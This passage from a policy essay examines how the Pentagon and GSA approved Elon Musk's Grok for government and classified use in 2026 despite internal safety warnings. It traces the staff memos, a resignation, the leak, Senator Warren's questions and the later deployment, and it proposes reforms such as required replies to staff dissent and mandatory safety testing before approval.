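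The department's leaders were unlikely to welcome those memos. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the GenAI.mil platform later that month. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) quotes him as saying that military AI should work "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications." The department's new AI strategy ordered the removal of "blockers," and Defense One (2026) lists "responsible AI," the subject of Johnson's division, among them.

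Johnson stepped down in mid-February. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he left partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to expand AI. Johnson has not confirmed this. When reporters asked, he pointed them to a LinkedIn post that praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations" without naming Grok. Johnson himself did not present his resignation as a protest, but the unnamed sources made it look like one. Golby argued that a senior officer's private resignation would become public in much the same way.

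The department lost the head of its red teaming, and outsiders learned about the memos. But Johnson left shortly before the final decision on classified use, so he wasn't there to object to it. In March Senator Elizabeth Warren's office claimed in *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) that his warnings had received "little to no attention." The Journal had reported only that the team sent the memos upwards, so outsiders can't tell whether the leadership overruled Johnson or never read the memos.

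### Approval, the leak and Warren's letter

On 23 February Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to let xAI put Grok on classified systems. xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that Anthropic was refusing at the time. The Journal's story appeared four days later.

Its reporters quoted the GSA report and described the conclusions of a classified review. These disclosures were leaks unless senior officials had quietly approved them, which Pozen's work suggests is always possible. The sources could lawfully have gone to an inspector general or taken the classified material to the congressional intelligence committees, but there is no public sign that they had. The leak came too late to influence the approval. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA took Claude off USAi, and Forst publicly supported the president, praising a "willingness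 to make hard calls" (GSA). USAi lost a model that the NSA's reviewers had preferred to Grok because of a political order unrelated to the model's test results.

The leak did inform Congress. On 15 March Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, sent Hegseth ten questions, citing the Journal's report of the internal warnings. She asked for a copy of the agreement and for summaries of the concerns that GSA, the NSA and Johnson had raised. She also asked whether the department had required xAI to address those concerns, whether Grok would help choose targets, and whether the department had put it through the usual testing and evaluation.

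Warren asked for a reply by 30 March, but neither she nor the department appears to have published one. She had also written to the department about the xAI contract in September 2025. As a member of the minority party, she could ask questions but couldn't issue a subpoena alone, so she had little power to act on the leak.

### What happened afterwards

The Pentagon went ahead, and in May xAI became one of seven companies with models on the department's classified networks (Reuters, *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, 2026). In June the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that Grok was already in use within Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting programme. He credited Maven with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Oman Observer, *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*). Maven originally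 ran on Claude, so his statement doesn't show how much Grok contributed to the strikes.

Stanley was giving evidence in a pollution lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had brought against xAI over gas turbines that it said the company ran at a data centre without permits. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the grounds that Grok was "one of only four" advanced models able to support national security work, as Gizmodo reported. Within four months of the approval, the government was citing its use of Grok as a reason to protect xAI. Opponents who lose the argument before deployment also have to show afterwards that the organisation can manage without the system.

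Grok reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, seven months later than Hegseth had promised. The platform serves about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT had both cleared Impact Level 5, the standard for storing sensitive unclassified data. That clearance covers data security and has little bearing on whether Grok complies with dangerous requests. The memos probably did little to cause the delay, since ChatGPT, which the Pentagon had announced for the platform in February, arrived on the same day.

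The department hasn't published any safety tests of Grok. When it relied on Claude, the department tested each new version before using it, so it may well have tested Grok too. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was still testing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google for classified systems. If that is right, some of the testing came after the approval.

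In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published its own tests. Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all gave information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The results support the GSA team's concern about Grok, and they don't refute the internal warnings, which were mostly that Grok was worse than its rivals.

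No public report has tied a serious government failure to Grok, though many possible failures, such as a leak of classified data or a poor targeting suggestion, would stay secret. In October, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Trump about a press report that he had spent hours talking to Grok in December 2025 and had asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. They also described an intelligence report alleging that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials found that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The letter does not name the chatbot.

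Civilian agencies made little use of Grok. Among more than 400 examples of government AI use that named a supplier, Reuters found three that involved xAI and 234 that involved OpenAI's technology. In April xAI lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because, according to an unnamed source, the chatbot didn't meet the department's requirements. A Pentagon source told Reuters that Grok is "just not the best model out there." The safety warnings may have contributed to Grok's low use, but the people who explained their choice to Reuters talked mainly about quality. If they are representative, competition from other models limited Grok's use in civilian government more than the objections did.

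### The officials' case

Gruenbaum defended GSA's decision to the Journal, saying that the agency had put Grok through "a comprehensive internal review process" and had "followed established procedures." GSA did test the model before announcing its September deal, which supports his account. But he had also sent the email about the White House's wishes, so he was defending his own decision. An agency can also follow every step of a review without answering the objection the review raises.

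Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argues that the Pentagon's mistake was to depend on one model, because suppliers overtake each other every few months and any of them might withdraw or fall behind. He also reports, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), that Maven's users found Grok "way faster" than Claude and ChatGPT. Dependence on one supplier is a real risk, and one that testers may undervalue. The argument was strongest in late February, when Google and OpenAI didn't yet have approval for classified work and Anthropic was about to lose its place. It weakened as other companies joined the classified networks, because the department could then have had several suppliers without xAI.

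Officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. This claim, like criticism of Grok, comes from unnamed people. The ability may reflect the same trait that worried GSA, since a model that readily does what it is told will also readily play an enemy commander. A tester could, without contradiction, approve Grok for war games and oppose using it to choose targets. The Pentagon seems to have approved it for more than war games, since Grok is now in Maven.

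The officials' strongest argument is that they had the authority to decide. Voters elected Trump, who appointed Hegseth and Forst, and none of the staff had a right to veto their decision. The available accounts suggest that the staff mostly accepted this, with the leaks as the main exception. They wrote down what they had found, one of them left, and nobody is reported to have sabotaged the deployment.

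### If staff had been owed a reply

Suppose the Pentagon had been required to give Johnson's team a written answer within 30 days from someone with the authority to decide, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must for staff who file a formal dissent. Between the memos and his departure, Johnson would have learned whether the leadership had overruled him, and on what grounds. If he had still left, he could have said publicly that he had received an answer and disagreed with it, without revealing anything secret. Warren could have asked for a specific document instead of a summary of concerns.

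A reply would also have helped at GSA. The natural answer to a finding about "unguarded configurations" is that agencies will have to add filters. If that answer is written down, it becomes a condition that somebody can check before each agency switches Grok on.

A memo probably wouldn't have changed the approval. Hegseth had announced in January that Grok was coming to GenAI.mil, and a secretary who regards responsible AI as a "blocker" can dismiss a memo in one sentence. But the reply would have recorded who accepted the risk and why, and that record is still missing.

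### If approval had required a test

A rule that no agency may approve a model until it has passed a safety test would have changed two earlier decisions. In August 2025, Gruenbaum could not have put Grok back on the list "ASAP" unless the safety team had already finished. In February 2026, the Pentagon would have needed results for classified use before it signed, and Warren's last question would have had an answer. The NSA's review and Johnson's memos would have become evidence for the test, rather than warnings officials could ignore.

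Somebody would have had to set the pass mark in advance. The Government Accountability Office's results suggest that under a rule that a model must never give dangerous help, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini would have failed along with Grok, and the government would have had no leading model to use. A workable rule would set a different limit for each use, lenient for a war game and strict for targeting, and would test the model with the filters its users will have.

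The government already has rules of this kind for some civilian uses. *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* (Branch, 2025), written on behalf of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that GSA's deal broke them. The rules don't cover national security systems, where the Grok decision mattered most. The Pentagon's leaders were unlikely to impose such a test on themselves weeks after ordering the removal of "blockers," so Congress would probably have had to require it by law. The law could still let the secretary waive a failed test by signing a waiver and sending it to the armed services committees.
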